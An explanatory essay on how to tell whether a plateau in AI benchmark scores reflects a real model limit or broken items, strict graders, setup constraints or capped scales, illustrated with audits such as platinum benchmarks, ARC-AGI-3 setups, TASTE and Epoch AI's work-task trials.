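The first check is whether the top models' scores differ by more than chance would explain. When two models have attempted the same items, only the items that one passed and the other failed help tell them apart. Suppose model B beats model A by eight items on a benchmark of 200. If B passed 20 items that A failed, and A passed 12 that B failed, the difference could easily be luck, because 32 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about one time in five. If the split was instead nine to one, chance would produce one at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The usual formula for two independent scores gives the same result in both cases, so it would miss the second difference. If an LLM judge did the grading, the gap also has to exceed the judge's minimum detectable difference.

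A clear gap between two models shows that at least the lower-scoring one isn't at the ceiling. A tie could come from a ceiling or from a limit the models share.

Two models with nearly equal average scores can also each lead in different subjects. On Epoch AI's composite index of benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part and trails 164 to 167 on software engineering. It is therefore worth testing each subject separately before concluding that progress has stopped.

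### Reading the failures that models share

The second check is to read the items that all the top models fail, together with their answers. The reader starts with items that show warning signs, such as strong models agreeing on the same "wrong" answer. For each failure, the reader decides whether the item was broken, the grader made a mistake, the setup cut the run short, or the model was wrong.

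In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked fifteen older benchmarks for faulty questions and answers. Developers had stopped using many of them because scores had levelled off at around 90 to 95%, and people usually blamed the remaining errors on bad labels. The researchers gave each question to several models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed contradictory or ambiguous questions. They called the results platinum benchmarks, meaning that a model should be able to score 100%.

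The table shows five of the fifteen, with the average number of errors per model before and after the repairs. The average scores follow from the error counts and the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Average score before | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 89% | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 94% | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
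| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97% | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (common sense) | 92% | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 92% | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

SVAMP and the MMLU questions had almost the same average score, so nobody could have told from the scores alone that three quarters of the errors on SVAMP came from the benchmark, while nearly all the errors on MMLU came from the models.

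The real mistakes were often basic. In one Winograd question, someone regrets stirring coffee with a pen because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen.

The MMLU result also shows that a real limit can be temporary. On the 268 repaired questions, models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, made between 1 and 5 errors, while the other models made between 6 and 62. The older kind of model had been limiting scores, and the newer kind removed most of that limit.

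Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives only a lower bound on the number of bad questions. If every model matches a wrong reference answer, or reads an ambiguous question the way its writer did, no model is marked wrong and the method misses the question.

### Testing the grader

The third check is to have a different kind of grader mark every answer again, because regrading only the failures can raise a score but never lower it. Subject experts then settle any disagreements between the graders.

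If a second grader gives nearly the same score, the grader probably isn't causing the plateau, unless both graders make the same mistake. If every model's score rises by a similar amount, the first grader was too strict. If the models' ranking changes, the first grader treated them differently, as PHYBench's did, and no single adjustment will correct the old scores.

For the fourth check, the evaluator gives the grader answers that experts have already marked. The evaluator can make known-good answers by rewriting correct ones in other valid forms, such as with decimals instead of fractions or different function names in a program, and known-bad answers by planting one mistake in a copy of each. The shares of good and bad answers that the grader accepts estimate s and f, respectively, in the formula for observed scores.

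A small test leaves a lot of room for error. A grader that rejects 5% of correct answers will still accept 60 in a row about 5% of the time, so 60 acceptances only show that s is probably above 95%. The correct answers in the test also have to resemble what strong models write. A pass for the benchmark's own solution is weak evidence, because the makers built the grader around that solution and it nearly always passes.

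### Auditing passes as well as failures

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and the best model passes 164 of them, or 82%. Experts review all 36 failures and find 20 broken items, 6 correct answers that the grader rejected, and 10 real mistakes. If they leave out the broken items and give credit for the 6 rejected answers, the model's accuracy is 170/180, or 94%.

That figure is too high, because nobody has looked for mistakes among the passes. The fifth check is therefore to review a random sample of passes too. Suppose 5% of the sampled passes turn out to be wrong answers that the grader accepted. About 8 of the 164 passes are then undeserved, and the accuracy on the 180 sound items is

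(164 − 8.2 + 6)/180 ≈ 90%

The model made about 18 mistakes on these items instead of ten, so auditing only the failures would have missed nearly half of them.

The benchmark and its grader still caused 26 of the 36 visible failures. By these figures, a perfect model would score about 87%, because it would lose the 20 broken items and the grader would reject about 4% of its correct answers on the rest. A new model that corrected all 18 mistakes would therefore gain only about five points on the leaderboard, partly because the grader had already given the old model credit for eight of them.

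The 5% also has a margin of error. If it came from two wrong answers in a sample of 40 passes, the full set of 164 passes could contain from 2 to 25 wrong answers, and the true accuracy would be between about 81% and 93%. A larger sample would narrow this range.

The calculation also assumes that the model failed every broken item. If the experts found an item that it passed by matching a wrong answer key, they would have to remove that item from both the passes and the total, and estimate how many more such passes there were.

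### Repairing the items and changing the setup

The sixth check is to repair the broken items and run the models again, including the older ones. If you run only the newest model on the repaired test, a higher score could come from the repairs or from the model. If an older model's score jumps after the repairs, the broken items were lowering it. If its score hardly changes, something else is limiting it. The people who make the repairs shouldn't see the models' answers, because the answers could influence their repairs. Failures that remain after repair, like the 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept missing in the Yale audit, are the best candidates for real limits.

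The seventh check is to vary the setup while keeping the items and the grader the same. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The score was 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own interface, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The run with the adapter cost $19,000 and the standard run $26,000, so extra spending can't explain the higher score.

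The effect persisted in the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model could solve every environment when it kept access to its earlier reasoning, so the 70.3% alone would understate its ability.

The standard score is still meaningful, because keeping useful notes is itself an ability and treating every company's model alike makes comparisons fairer. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores in the standard setup can also still rise, while the score of OpenAI's model in the adapted setup cannot. Which score to trust depends on whether the question is what a model can do at its best or how it compares with others under the same conditions.

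If an evaluator tries more time, other tools and a larger text budget without any gain, that is some evidence that the setup isn't the limit. But the evidence is weak if the evaluator didn't try the change that matters. For example, giving GPT-6 Astra more computing time wouldn't have revealed that it was losing its earlier reasoning.

### Moving to a measure without a maximum

The last check is to measure the same ability on a scale that doesn't end at 100%, such as the speed of a program. If the new measure keeps rising while the old score stays flat, the old scale was the limit.

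*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts at choosing experiments, reports both a normalised score and a compute multiplier. The multiplier expresses better choices as an equivalent amount of extra computing. It has been doubling every 3.0 months, while the normalised score shows no break in its trend. But a multiplier can overstate progress, because a small gain produces a large multiplier if the baseline would need far more computing to match it.

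A unit with no maximum, such as hours, doesn't help if the tasks are too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks to estimate the model's time horizon when it doesn't write out its reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. The estimate was 7.2 hours, with an interval that ran from 13 minutes to no upper limit. Narrowing the interval would require harder tasks, including some that the model fails.

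### What each cause predicts

The eight checks can give conflicting results when several causes are at work, but each cause on its own should leave a fairly distinct pattern:

| Cause | What reviewers should find | What should raise or separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the model | Wrong answers to sound items, which independent graders also reject | A better model |
| Setup | Runs that ended early, missing tools or lost notes | More time, other tools or better memory |
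| Broken items | Valid answers that don't match the key or the tests | Repaired items, even with old models |
| Grader that rejects correct answers | Known-good answers fail in certain forms | A different grader for the same answers |
| Judges with different tastes | The order of models changes with the judge | More judges of different kinds |
| Items that are too easy | Few failures, and most passes hold up | Harder items |
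| Rubric or scale with a low maximum | Full marks for answers of unequal quality | New criteria, side-by-side comparison or an uncapped measure |
| Poor feedback in training | Real mistakes that persist as training goes on | Better rewards or critiques during training |

A model limit is the hardest cause of a plateau to establish because researchers have to rule out all the others. The evidence is strongest when they can also show that a better model would have scored higher on their test.

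### Concepts that models fail to convey

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) found plateaus that survived several of these checks. They studied how well one language model can communicate a concept to another. The first model might be told to label jokes by whether each ends with a surprise. The second model sees the labeled jokes, but not the instruction, and writes down the rule it infers. The first model then labels new jokes twice, once under the original rule and once under the inferred one. The more closely the two sets of labels match, the better the concept was communicated.

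The researchers did this for 1,270 concepts, mostly criteria for judging things such as humour, fiction, peer reviews and computer code. They paired 14 open models of very different sizes and plotted the results against the models' general capability. For 884 concepts, the curve was still rising at the most capable model. For another 321, it had levelled off at or above a threshold the researchers had set, and for the other 65 it had levelled off below that threshold.

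The threshold came from how well the three best models conveyed planted rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. A program can compute the correct labels for these rules, so they work like known-good answers. The threshold shows that the method can register higher values than the 65 concepts reached.

Spangher and colleagues then looked for other explanations. The models labelled the 65 concepts as reliably as the others, so inconsistent labelling wasn't the cause. Giving the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help. All 65 stayed below the threshold even with GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models. With 1,270 curves, a few could look flat by chance, so the GPT-5.6 result is a useful check because that model played no part in fitting them.

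The researchers also suspected that examples might convey what a definition couldn't, so they added four labelled examples to the instructions for 449 concepts. The average gain for two of the models was about 0.006 bits of information, and three smaller models did slightly worse.

Many of the 65 concepts, such as comic voice or a community's in-jokes, depend on who wrote a text and for whom. People can often agree about them. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and in 76% of these, agreement was moderate to high. For example, trained annotators judging whom a dark-humour meme mocked reached a kappa of 0.72.

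Those studies show that people can share the concepts, but not that people would pass the same test. The annotators were trained, and some worked with images or television scenes instead of plain text. Some of the 65 concepts also depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a writer keeps up the same persona across a body of work. Without those facts, even a much better model might score no higher, and the limit would then lie partly in the text the models were given.

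### Judging research proposals

A gap in research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, is much less certain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and ten researchers scored them. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

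With 92 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error around 60% would be about ten points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The human figure comes from 85 pairs and has a margin of about nine points. The 17-point difference between the two accuracies has a margin of about 13 points, so it would be statistically significant.

But the pairs aren't independent, because they come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. If the overlap removes more than about 40% of the information, the margin exceeds 17 points and the difference is no longer significant.

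Fable 5's 60% is also the highest of 19 results. If all 19 models had preferences unrelated to the researchers', their scores would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about five points. The best would typically land near 60% and the worst near 41%, almost exactly the range Baig and colleagues report. This comparison is rough because the models aren't independent of each other either, but the scores alone don't show that any model can do the task.

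Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result wasn't just luck. Its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. Both comparisons use the same pairs, though, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

So it is doubtful whether the best model is above chance, but the gap between people and a typical model is better supported. A model at 50% is 27 points below the human estimate, and that difference would still be significant even if the overlap between pairs halved the information in the data.

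The labels needed a lot of work before they were usable. At first, researchers agreed only 53% of the time with colleagues who had rated the same proposals. Pairs of researchers then discussed and revised their scores. Discussion alone didn't help: agreement across all the revised preferences was 49%. Among revised preferences held with strong confidence, it was 68%. Keeping only preferences with a score difference of at least two points on a five-point scale raised agreement further.

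Baig and colleagues therefore measured the models only on the clearer cases. This makes the test fairer, but it also means the 77% doesn't describe how well researchers agree about proposals in general. The 77% is not the ceiling either, just as the experts' 71% agreement was not the ceiling on GDPval.

Part of the models' difficulty came from how they applied the instructions. Each proposal answered a question, and the researchers had been told to give little weight to how well it did so. The models were given the same guidance but still gave the question too much weight. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Those pairs make up a fifth of the test, so this accounts for at most three or four points of the overall gap.

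The researchers' preferences may also be a poor guide to which research would succeed. They had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, three for each of five questions, which is about six minutes per proposal before any discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. If the labels are partly arbitrary, a model with better judgement than the researchers could still get a low score.

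Other tests suggest that the weakness is real but narrower than a general lack of taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. On *TasteVal*, which tests the choice of experiments, the best model beat the expert baseline. Choosing experiments may be easier to learn than choosing a research question because the results come back sooner.

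### Whole pieces of professional work

Models can still be improving on hard tasks when their scores are low. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an AI agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better software around them, so some of the rise may come from that software.

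Epoch AI tried something similar with tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with an average of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

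The average scores are more useful for diagnosis than that verdict, which gives all six models a zero. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's models had plateaued, and a ceiling in the test can't be the cause, because Fable 5.2 scored well above 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so the hand-graded scores show a difference that doesn't appear in the index.

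The failures that Hong describes also seem to come from the models themselves. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so such a model would be a poor grader for the same tasks.

The standard is still Epoch AI's own, and another employer might accept work that Epoch AI would send back. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.
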